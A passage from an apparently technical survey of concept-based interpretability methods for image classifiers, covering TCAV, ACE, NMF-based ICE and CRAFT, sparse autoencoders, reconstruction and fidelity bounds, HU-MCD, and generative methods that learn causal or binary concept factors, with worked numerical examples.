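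"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on a case where the right answer was roughly known. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how far it relied on the object, and the TCAV scores followed this accuracy. For cabs, the object mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the object's importance rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the object or the caption mattered more to two of the networks, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

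In one example, a network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, although it is a sign of a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as 2, so its sensitivity to these aneurysms may explain the error.

The score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity. This may be why, in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, it was 1.0 for a colour that the network ignored. If g is linear, as it is after the last hidden layer of many networks, its gradient is the same for every image. The score can then only be 0 or 1, however small the effect.

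Later work has replaced parts of the procedure. Concept activation regions (2022) allow a curved boundary between the two groups of pictures, and *FastCAV* (2025) computes the direction more efficiently while producing similar explanations. But the user still has to think of the concept and find pictures of it.

### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that removes the need for labelled examples. ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records the activations. It then groups segments with similar activations by k-means clustering, which assigns each segment to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. After discarding segments that lie far from their centre,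 ACE treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

The clusters have no names until people give them one. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six segments, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. They also described clusters in one word. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% of participants chose the most common word for a cluster or a synonym of it.

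Ghorbani and colleagues tested how important the concepts were by removing them from 1,000 images. Without the top five concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey.

They also pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these jumbled pictures to the right class. For those classes, the arrangement of the parts therefore seems to matter little, which a list of concepts and importance scores would not show.

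ACE loses information at several points. It assigns each segment to at most one cluster, discards outliers, and uses enlarged segments on a plain background, which are unlike the network's training images. It also doesn't measure how much of the network's computation the remaining clusters account for.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

Matrix factorisation makes this loss measurable. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, call their version ICE. It collects the activations of many image regions in a matrix A, with one row per region and one column per unit of the layer. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to A:

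minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U records how strongly the concepts are present in one region. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because nothing is negative, concepts can only add to one another and never cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The method suits the many networks whose activations are never negative.

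For example, suppose a layer has three units, and four regions from photographs of planes produce these activations:

| Region | Activations | Coefficient of direction 1 | Coefficient of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce every row exactly. For instance, region 4 is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). If region 1 shows a wing and region 2 shows sky, a person would call the directions "wing" and "sky". The middle unit responds to both, so examining the units one at a time would not separate the two concepts.

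ICE works best at the end of the network, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If the weights for "plane" are (1, 3, −1), each unit of wing adds 2 + 3 = 5 to the score, and each unit of sky adds 3 − 3 = 0. Region 4 then scores 10, all from the wing, because the sky in it doesn't affect the score.

TCAV can go wrong in the same example if the user's pictures of sky include a few planes. The learned direction may then lean slightly towards "wing", for example (0.2, 1.1, 3). A step along it raises the score by 0.2 + 3.3 − 3 = 0.5. Every image now has a positive sensitivity, so sky gets a TCAV score of 1.0.

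NMF has a similar problem when concepts occur together. If only regions 3 and 4 were available, NMF could return their own activations, (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3), as the two directions. These would also reproduce the data exactly, but each would mix wing with sky. Both solutions meet the objective equally well, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation and allows negative values. They replaced the activations with each method's reconstruction of them and checked whether the classifier's output stayed the same. PCA preserved the output best, NMF came close and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, the replacement lowered accuracy by 2–5% for NMF and PCA.

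The ranking changed when 157 people had to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts, each shown through sample images:

| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday images | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday images | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants also described the concepts in one or two words of their own, because a list of ready-made names could make concepts seem clearer than they are. Their descriptions agreed to a similar degree for all three methods, except that agreement was lower for PCA on birds.

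### Finer concepts and a better measure of importance

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, applies NMF to square crops of images. Networks are often trained on crops, which also avoid the artificial backgrounds of ACE. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the components. Asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or with one of these sub-concepts, participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

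CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies each concept's coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the one for i)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are fixed. This index captures interactions that an average effect misses. If the two switches of the exclusive-or example turn on and off at random, each has an index of 1, because the output still varies fully when the other switch is fixed. However, the index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

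Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations in order of importance and measured how much the class score fell. The score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by the Sobol index than by TCAV, which suggests that the Sobol index better identifies the concepts the network depends on.

They also tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Participants studied images with the classifier's outputs and an explanation, then guessed its output on new images. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanation:

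| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (biased classifier) | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people most when the classifier had a bias to discover. On images of leaves, it was barely better than a heat map, and on images of foxes, people did worse with its explanations than without any.

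Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) still use NMF to discover concepts in *Beyond Heatmaps*. They extract concepts from a trained network in the same way as CRAFT, then train a new classifier that predicts through those concepts. For ResNet-50 on everyday images, the reconstruction error was 0.40 with NMF, 0.38 with PCA and 0.50 with k-means. Instability was 0.09 with NMF, 0.28 with PCA and 0.01 with k-means, so NMF is a compromise between reconstruction accuracy and stability. For skin lesions, they add names such as "pigment-pattern-like" to the concepts afterwards. The names play no part in training, so a wrong name would not affect the classifier's accuracy.

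### Sparse autoencoders

NMF typically describes a class with 10 to 25 directions. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than the layer has units, but only a few of them are active for any one input. *ESSI* (2026) explains that single units in a network usually respond to seemingly unrelated things, and that researchers proposed sparse autoencoders to separate these. In a common design, an encoder computes the strength of each concept as

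vᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · z + βᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ and the offset βᵢ are learned. A decoder multiplies each concept's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero. The encoder handles a new image in one pass, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem.

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders has been on language models, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers also applied them to vision. *ESSI* searches for concepts in a vision model and allows a concept to correspond to several autoencoder units. *ClasSAE* (2026) aligns the autoencoder's units with the classes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the assumption, made by most of the methods in this section, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

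Alshami and colleagues compared five concept bottleneck models that discover their concepts without labels. The models with sparse autoencoders found concepts that were more coherent and less likely to mix several meanings. The researchers measured coherence by representing each concept's image regions with another vision network, DINOv2, and averaging the similarity between pairs of regions. This requires no human judges, but regions that DINOv2 represents similarly may not look alike to a person. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses annotated concepts as the standard instead. Technical scores can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Kůr and colleagues cite SAEBench, a benchmark for language models, in which better scores on indirect measures did not always lead to better results in practical tests of interpretability.

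### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

Clustering, NMF and sparse autoencoders all have the same structure in the framework of Kůr and colleagues. An encoder E turns activations into concept values, and a decoder D turns the concept values back into activations. In NMF, for instance, E finds the best non-negative coefficients for an image and D multiplies them by the concept directions. Together they form a concept autoencoder A. Passing the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier gives the reconstructed predictor,

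f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))).

Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root mean square over a distribution of inputs:

- **Reconstruction error, RE:** the difference between the activations h(x) and their rebuilt version D(E(h(x))).
- **Fidelity error, FE:** the difference between the classifier's output f(x) and the reconstructed predictor's output f_A(x).
- **Completeness error, CE:** the smallest difference from f(x) that any function of the concept values can achieve.

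Completeness therefore concerns only whether the concept values contain enough information to recover the output. The errors satisfy

CE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE.

The completeness error cannot exceed the fidelity error because the reconstructed predictor is a function of the concept values, and the best such function is at least as good. If the activations move by a distance d, the output of g moves by at most L · d. Averaging this over all inputs gives the bound on the fidelity error. TCAV has no decoder, so the result does not apply to it.

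In the plane example, L is the length of the weight vector (1, 3, −1), which is √11, or about 3.32. Suppose a new region has activations (4.3, 2.4, 3.2). The closest combination of wing and sky is (4, 3, 3), at a distance of 0.7. The classifier's score is 4.3 + 7.2 − 3.2 = 8.3, while the reconstructed predictor's score is 10. The fidelity error is 1.7, which is within the bound of 3.32 × 0.7, or about 2.3.

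The framework also covers the contributions of individual concepts. If D and g are both linear, apart from constant terms, the reconstructed score is exactly a constant plus one contribution per concept. Each concept's contribution is then the same whether we measure it by adding the concept to an empty representation or by removing it from the full one. But these contributions explain the reconstructed predictor, not the original classifier, so for the new region they add up to 10 rather than the classifier's actual score of 8.3.

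Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the bounds are for a ResNet-50, using 25,000 images in each of three runs and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last residual stage, slightly earlier in the network. These ratios were nearly the same for every method, including NMF and a sparse autoencoder. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which all the error lies in the direction that affects the output most. The real errors lay mostly in directions that had little effect on the class scores.

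They also trained new final stages on the concept values, but these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the reconstructed predictor was already close to the best they could find. Their sparse autoencoder had at most 50 concepts for a layer with 2,048 channels. Researchers usually train much wider ones, which this experiment does not cover.

With a nonlinear decoder, the contributions no longer add up exactly. A bound on their error still holds, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it is of little practical use.

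None of these errors depends on whether people can recognise the concepts. If E and D pass the activations through unchanged, all three errors are zero, and the "concepts" are the network's original units. PCA comes close to this case in practice. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it reproduced the classifiers' outputs best, yet participants matched its concepts correctly only 38% to 57% of the time.

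### Making complete concepts recognisable

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a method from 2023, represents each concept by several directions and puts everything the concepts leave out into a remainder. The explanation is complete by construction, because the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. This is true even for poor concepts, so the useful measure is how much of the score the concepts explain without the remainder.

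*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps MCD's way of scoring concepts but changes how it finds them. MCD works with the cells of a coarse grid over the image, so its concepts often have blocky outlines that cut across objects. The paper's method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to cut images along the outlines of objects and parts. It then groups the segments by their activations and finds the main directions within each group.

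HU-MCD also avoids ACE's plain backgrounds and resizing. It passes a segment's outline through the network's layers along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the segment, because filling in the edge there could erase the segment's shape.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested the three methods on a ResNet50 and ten classes of everyday images. 41 participants saw an image with one region highlighted and were asked to pick the matching concept from five. They could select up to three concepts, or none.

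| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts that participants called recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts both recognisable and described differently from the others shown | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

Participants could often recognise an MCD concept on its own but not tell it from the others, because the concepts within a class were very similar. The result for ACE is far below the 99% in its original study, where people only had to pick the odd one out of six segments, so results from different recognisability tests are hard to compare.

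The better segments carry the risk of making sense to people whatever the classifier has learned, because the Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had drawn or approved. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore also tested the importance rankings by masking concepts in 500 images, starting with the most important. The classifier's accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's ranking than with ACE's or MCD's. When they started from a fully masked image and revealed the concepts one by one, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD, and ACE was hardly better than a random order.

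HU-MCD also found concepts that could be shortcuts, such as human hands in pictures of the tailed frog. Its importance scores currently work only for layers connected to the output by linear steps alone, and the human study covered just ten classes.

### Editing activations and editing inputs

ACE and HU-MCD test a concept's importance by changing pixels, while CRAFT changes the concept coefficients inside the network. In the plane example, setting the sky coefficient of region 4 to zero changes its activations from (4, 3, 3) to (4, 2, 0). As with the erasures of Canizales and colleagues, there may be no photograph that produces these values. If there is none, the test measures g's output for activations that never occur in use.

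Even if such a photograph exists, it may differ from the original in more than the missing sky. Earlier layers combine neighbouring pixels, so replacing the sky around a real wing could also weaken the network's response to the wing, whereas editing the coefficient leaves that response at 2. The effect of the edit can therefore differ from the causal concept effect, which compares outputs on two inputs. A small reconstruction error does not rule out this difference, because the error is an average over unedited inputs and excludes altered activations.

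Masking pixels tests a concept by changing the input. However, it produces unusual pictures, as the grey patch over the bicycle did, and it cannot remove concepts such as size or colour.

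## Learning factors that move the prediction

Changing the latent factors of a generative model can alter size or colour, which masking cannot do, but these factors may not affect the classifier's prediction. To find factors that do affect it, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the classifier in the generative model's training. Their method needs no labelled concepts and no prior knowledge of how concepts cause one another.

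The code has two groups of factors. Changing the causal factors α should change the classifier's output, while the other factors β describe the rest of the variation in the data. A generator g turns both into an input g(α, β). The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the split with a classifier that recognises colours. Training should make α control an object's colour and β its shape, so that only a change in α alters the output.

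Before training, nothing distinguishes the two groups of factors. All the factors are independent, follow the same normal distribution and affect the picture. Training then makes α control whatever the classifier responds to.

The explanation is a series of pictures. A user varies α in small steps while keeping β fixed, and watches how the picture changes and when the label changes. Repeating this for many inputs shows what the classifier responds to in general. To explain a single decision, the user encodes the input that was classified and varies its α.

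### Influence and fidelity

Training looks for the generator that maximises

C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

The first term, C, is the information flow from all the causal factors together to the classifier's label Y. The second term, D, measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the data, and λ is its weight. For images, the generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, and D is the autoencoder's standard training objective.

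For these independent factors, the information flow equals the mutual information, which is how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the label on average. To estimate it, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues draw random values of α and combine each with several random values of β. They decode every combination, run the classifier on the pictures and average the class probabilities for each α. The flow is high if these averages clearly favour one class for each α and the favoured class changes with α.

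In the main experiments, each training step used 100 values of α with 25 values of β each. The classifier therefore processed 2,500 generated pictures per step, or 20 million over the 8,000 steps. Training also uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected in a published review of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper that a measure of statistical association can never measure causation. This objection is too strong for generated pictures, because the training procedure chooses α at random. Whether the result also holds for real pictures depends on how well the generator imitates them.

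Both terms are necessary. Without the influence term, the result would be an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a single factor could mix a feature the classifier uses with others it doesn't use. The generator could produce inputs unlike anything in the data if the fidelity term were removed, as long as those inputs received different labels.

### A classifier with one straight boundary

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a simple classifier. The data follow a standard normal distribution, which forms a round cloud, and a flat boundary through its centre separates the two classes. The classifier gives an input x the label 1 with probability Φ(a · x). Here a is the normal of the boundary, a vector perpendicular to it, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The generator is linear too:

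x = αw + Vβ + noise.

The single causal factor, α, moves the input along the direction w, and the other factors, β, move it along the columns of V. If all these directions have the same fixed length, then for every positive λ the objective is highest when w is parallel to a and the columns of V are perpendicular to a and to one another. Changing α then moves the input straight across the boundary, while changing β moves it parallel to the boundary.

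The proof uses the probability of label 1 for a given α, averaged over β and the noise:

p(Y = 1 | α) = Φ( α (a · w) / √(1 + ‖Vᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²) ),

where γ is the variance of the noise. Over all values of α, both labels are equally likely whatever the directions are, so the uncertainty that α can remove is always 1 bit. The influence is greatest when the probabilities for each α are as far from 0.5 as possible. This requires the largest possible a · w, which makes w parallel to a, and the smallest possible Vᵀa, which makes the other directions perpendicular to a.

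For example, take a = (2, 0) in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other and no noise. At α = 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.98 if w is parallel to a, 0.79 if it is at 45 degrees to a, and 0.50 if it is perpendicular, in which case α has no influence. The generated inputs form the same round cloud in all three cases, so the fidelity term is equal and does not favor the parallel direction.

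The formula also shows how the influence term fails without the fidelity term. If w could have any length, a longer w would always increase the influence, and the generated inputs would move farther from the data.

### A classifier with two conditions

The two terms conflict when the classifier's output depends on two conditions. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' second example, the classifier gives the label 1 a high probability only if both coordinates of the input are positive. The generator has only two factors, both causal. The influence term favours a generator in which both factors move the input along the same diagonal over one in which each factor controls one condition.

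A calculation with sharp boundaries and no noise shows why. If each factor controls one coordinate, both coordinates are positive a quarter of the time. The label then has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the factors removes all of it. If both factors point along the diagonal, the coordinates are always both positive or both negative, so each label occurs half the time and knowing the factors removes a full bit.

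The information flow is higher, but the explanation is worse. A user would see one property although the classifier checks two, and would never see an input that meets only one of the conditions. The real data contain many such inputs, so the fidelity term penalizes this solution. In simulations, both factors lay close to the diagonal when λ was small, and the angle between them grew towards 90 degrees as λ increased. A higher information flow therefore does not indicate a better explanation if the generator imitates the data less well.

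Even a large λ does not make each factor represent a single condition. Once the two directions are at right angles, rotating both by the same angle changes neither the cloud of generated inputs nor the joint information flow, so a factor that mixes the conditions scores as well as one that isolates a condition. This is consistent with the method's stated aim, which is to separate what is relevant to the classifier from what is irrelevant, not to match each factor to a meaningful feature.

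O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also considered adding up each factor's separate flow. In the simulations, this was the only one of their four measures of influence that did not favour putting both factors on the diagonal. They still chose the joint flow because it counts effects that arise only when factors act together, as in an exclusive-or. They acknowledge that separate flows might make the factors easier to visualise.

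### Choosing the number of factors and the weight

Since a poor choice of λ can hide a condition, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues provide a procedure for setting it together with the number of factors:

1. Train with the fidelity term alone and add factors until fidelity stops improving. This gives the total number of factors.
2. Turn one of the other factors into a causal factor, and raise λ until fidelity is again close to its level in step 1.
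3. Repeat step 2 until the influence stops rising, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

The procedure requires training the generative model many times. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the procedure gave one causal factor, seven other factors and λ = 0.05.

The information flow cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 1.10 nats for three classes (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a classifier of clothes, the flow reached 1.03 nats, so at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the label remained. Someone who knew only the causal factors could therefore predict the classifier's label with an error of at most 5%.

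O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour, but this guarantee applies only to pictures that the generator produces from random codes. If real pictures contain a detail that the generator cannot draw, the classifier may depend on it without lowering the flow.

The size of the generative model matters for the same reason. The researchers varied it from about 12,000 to 324,000 parameters. The smallest version could not reach satisfactory influence and fidelity at once. Its factors still roughly separated what the classifier used from what it didn't use, but its pictures only weakly resembled the training pictures. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that, for large photographs, the generative model might need a capacity similar to the classifier's.

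### Digits and clothes

The first experiment used digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The classifier, a network with two convolutional layers, told 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. Varying the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, and the label changed accordingly. The other seven factors controlled style, such as thickness and slant, and did not affect the label.

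O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare these results with heat maps from four popular methods. A heat map can't separate the loops of an 8 from the thickness of its lines, because both involve the same pixels. Two reviewers pointed out that the comparison is only illustrative, since a heat map and a series of pictures are different kinds of explanation. One of them also doubted that such a series would help people who did not already know what to look for. Most people know how a 3 differs from an 8, but a series of altered medical scans could be much harder to interpret.

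For the digits 1, 4 and 9, the researchers used two causal factors and two other factors. As one causal factor increased, the left branch of a 4 gradually closed into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed in place.

The quantitative test used T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The classifier was 95.2% accurate, and the generative model had two causal factors and four others. The information flow to the label was large for each causal factor and small for each of the other four.

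O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then encoded the validation images, replaced one factor in each code with a random value, and decoded the result. Randomising a causal factor greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomising any other factor had a negligible effect. They also report the accuracy on images encoded and decoded without a change, which separates the loss caused by the edit from the loss caused by the autoencoder. Goyal and colleagues' encoded estimates fell far short of the true effects, which shows why this control is necessary.

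The two measures ranked the causal factors differently. As one reviewer noticed, the second factor had the higher information flow, but randomising the first reduced accuracy more. One possible reason is that the factors interact, which single-factor flows can miss. The measures also use different images, since the flow is computed from random codes and the accuracy from codes of real images, in which the factors may not be independent.

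The test uses the same generator and classifier as training, so it mainly confirms that training achieved its aim. It does not measure whether people understand the factors, and the paper includes no user study. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call for such research and warn that explanations built from neural networks, which are themselves hard to understand, could give false assurance that a classifier is fair.

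### Several strokes in one factor

A classifier of 3s and 8s is an easy case because a prediction can change to only one other class. Tran and colleagues also applied the method to their classifier of the letters A to F, using ten continuous factors, three of them causal. The most influential factor altered the bottom, middle and right strokes. Decreasing it turned one D into a B and another D into a C. For the letters A and B, increasing it changed whether the middle stroke was present, but it also changed the shape of the right stroke, which should not have mattered to the class.

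This factor clearly influences the output, but a user could not use it to complete the sentence "this letter is a D because…". One of the NeurIPS reviewers had already complained that the causal factors were "un-nameable". The evidence from the letters is limited, since it consists of pictures for a single factor and comes from researchers proposing a rival method. Still, the result fits the objective, because the influence term rewards a factor for changing the label, whatever the new label is and however many strokes have to change. Changing the same factor can therefore move two Ds into different classes if their other factors differ.

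### What later methods kept and dropped

*OrphicX* (2022) applies the approach to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. It keeps the generative model, the causal factors and the information flow, but explains a decision with a small part of the graph instead of a series of pictures. It adds backdoor adjustment, a standard formula for removing the influence of common causes when estimating an effect.

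*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) keeps the generative model and the interventions but drops the search for unnamed factors. It starts from a set of attributes and estimates which codes go with their current values. It then changes an attribute, generates a picture from a code that fits the new value and runs the classifier on that picture. It uses the results to score each attribute for necessity and for sufficiency. Users know what each attribute means but cannot discover one that is missing from the set.

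O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also suggested using their factors to find the smallest change that alters a decision. Searching over eight factors is far easier than searching over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *LeapFactual* (2025), a method for producing such counterfactual images, likewise distinguishes the class-related information in a code from the rest. It criticises earlier methods that have to retrain a generative model for every new classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method also requires this retraining, because the classifier is part of its training objective.

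Other methods don't need gradients. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani et al.) uses only the classifier's responses to queries. It learns a causal graph over interpretable features, allowing for unmeasured common causes. The graph can then show which features influence the prediction and which are only correlated with it. *OCCAM* (2026) also needs only queries. It removes individual concepts from an image and records how the class scores change.

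O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method also requires a dataset, though not necessarily the classifier's training data. The explanation covers only properties that vary in the chosen dataset. *UNBOX* (2026) works without any data or gradients by using feedback from a language model to search for words that describe each class.

Tran and colleagues kept the variational autoencoder and the information flow, but replaced the continuous causal factors with binary ones and dropped the independence assumption.

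## Learning concepts that are either present or absent

Tran and colleagues want to explain a letter E by noting that it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke but no right stroke. They point out that people often tell categories apart by such parts, as they tell a zebra from a horse by its stripes. A continuous factor doesn't suit this kind of explanation, because gradually lowering it can take a letter through several classes. A binary concept has only one other value, so changing it gives one alternative picture to compare with the original.

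### A switch multiplied by its variant

Each concept i has a switch γᵢ, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. It also has a variant αᵢ, which describes the concept's appearance. The decoder, the network that draws the picture, receives only their product:

ψᵢ = γᵢ · αᵢ.

Suppose the variant of the bottom stroke is 1.3, which might stand for a fairly long stroke. The decoder receives 1.3 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The length of an absent stroke therefore can't affect the picture.

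The decoder also receives global variants β, which describe properties of the whole letter, such as its slant and width. With M concepts, the full code is (ψ₁, …, ψ_M, β). For the letters, Tran and colleagues used three concepts with one variant each, plus seven global variants, so the decoder received ten numbers.

To encode an image, one network estimates the probability that each switch is on, and another estimates a distribution for each variant. A user can then flip one switch, keep everything else the same, and decode the result.

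Statisticians already used the product of a switch and a continuous value to decide which variables belong in a model, and variational sparse coding used it to describe images. Those models usually have many switches. Tran and colleagues use only a few, because they expect that a small number of concepts is often enough to tell the classes apart.

### Keeping the variants away from zero

Most variational autoencoders draw their factors from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about 8% of the values lie within 0.1 of zero. If αᵢ is one of these values, the product is close to 0 even when the switch is on. Decoders usually produce similar pictures for similar codes, so the stroke would be almost invisible, as if the switch were off.

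This would undermine both parts of the code. Turning on the switch would sometimes leave the label unchanged, which would lower the concept's measured effect. Moving the variant towards zero could erase the stroke and change the label, which only the switch should do. Allowing negative values would be worse, because "off" would then lie in the middle of the range for "on".

Tran and colleagues therefore use a shifted folded normal distribution. They draw a number n from a normal distribution and set the variant to |n| + δ, with δ = 0.5 in all their experiments. A draw of −0.8 becomes 1.3, and 0.03 becomes 0.53. Folding alone would remove the negative values but leave many values close to zero. With the shift, a concept that is on always has a value of at least 0.5, while one that is off is exactly 0.

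This guarantees a gap in the code values but not a visible difference in the picture, because the decoder could still learn to draw a very faint stroke for a value of 0.5. Training discourages such faint strokes by favouring switches that change the classifier's output.

### The three parts of the loss

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L(X) = average over x in X of [ L_VAE(x) + λ_R · L_R(x) ] + λ_CE · L_CE(X).

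Here X is the set of images, and the weights λ_R and λ_CE set the importance of the last two parts.

L_VAE is the usual loss of a variational autoencoder, adapted to the new code:

L_VAE(x) = reconstruction error + λ₁ · [ D(β) + average of D(αᵢ) ] + λ₂ · average of D(γᵢ).

Each D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for that part of the code and a standard distribution. The standard distribution is the shifted folded normal for the variants and a fixed probability of being on for the switches. The researchers use a continuous approximation of the switches during training because a strict switch jumps from 0 to 1 and provides no useful gradient.

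L_R penalises edits that are hard to interpret, according to rules the user can choose. L_CE, the causal term, is the negative of the information flow from all the switches together to the classifier's label Y, so minimising the loss increases the flow.

### Estimating the causal term

With only a few switches, the algorithm can go through every combination γ of on and off:

1. Encode the images to get the probability that each switch is on in each image.
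2. For each combination, calculate its probability in every image by multiplying the probabilities of the individual settings. Average the results over the images to get p\*(γ), the estimated share of the data with that combination.
3. Decode the combination with several random sets of variants, run the classifier on the pictures and average the class probabilities. This gives p(Y | γ).
4. Average these class probabilities over all the combinations, weighted by p\*(γ), to get p(Y).

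The information flow is then

I(γ → Y) = Σ over γ of p\*(γ) · Σ over y of p(y | γ) log [ p(y | γ) / p(y) ].

Tran and colleagues prove that these ordinary conditional probabilities give the same result as interventions on all the switches. The switches may depend on one another, but nothing else in the model influences both the switches and the picture.

The result holds only for the switches taken together. A single switch can have high mutual information with the label because it is correlated with another switch that the classifier responds to, so measuring the effect of one switch still requires flipping it.

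Every additional switch doubles the number of combinations. Three switches have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, and the algorithm has to decode and classify several pictures for each combination. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid this growth by drawing random values of their causal factors, and sampling combinations at random could avoid it here too. Like their method, this one needs the classifier's gradients during training.

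### Why the switches must be free to occur together

Step 2 is the main difference from the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which treats the factors as independent. For example, suppose there are two switches and two images, and the encoder gives both switches a 0.9 probability of being on in the first image and 0.1 in the second.

| Combination | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average, p\*(γ) | If the switches were independent |
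|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Only the first on | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only the second on | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Both off | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each switch is on half the time overall, so if the two were independent, every combination would have a probability of 0.25. Averaged over the images, however, the switches are usually both on or both off. The encoder treats them as independent within each image, but they are correlated across images because an image with a higher probability of turning one switch on also tends to have a higher probability of turning on the other.

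Assuming that the switches are independent changes the causal term. Suppose the classifier gives one label when exactly one switch is on and another otherwise. Under independence, both labels are equally likely and the information flow is 1 bit. With p\*(γ), exactly one switch is on only 18% of the time, and the flow is 0.68 bits. If the encoder became certain about both images, neither would have exactly one switch on, so the flow would fall to zero, but the calculation that assumes independence would still give 1 bit.

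This error could distort training. The reconstruction term barely constrains combinations that the encoder never uses, so the decoder can produce any image for them. If the causal term gives these combinations a large weight, training can increase the estimated flow by producing images that change the label but have little to do with the data. Weighting the combinations by p\*(γ) removes this gain.

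But it doesn't make those pictures realistic. If two concepts always go together in the data, flipping one of them produces a combination that the decoder never drew in training, and neither the reconstruction term nor the causal term has shaped the resulting picture. Goyal and colleagues encountered the same problem with cars and bicycles. Better weights improve the estimate of the joint flow, but they can't supply examples of one concept without the other.

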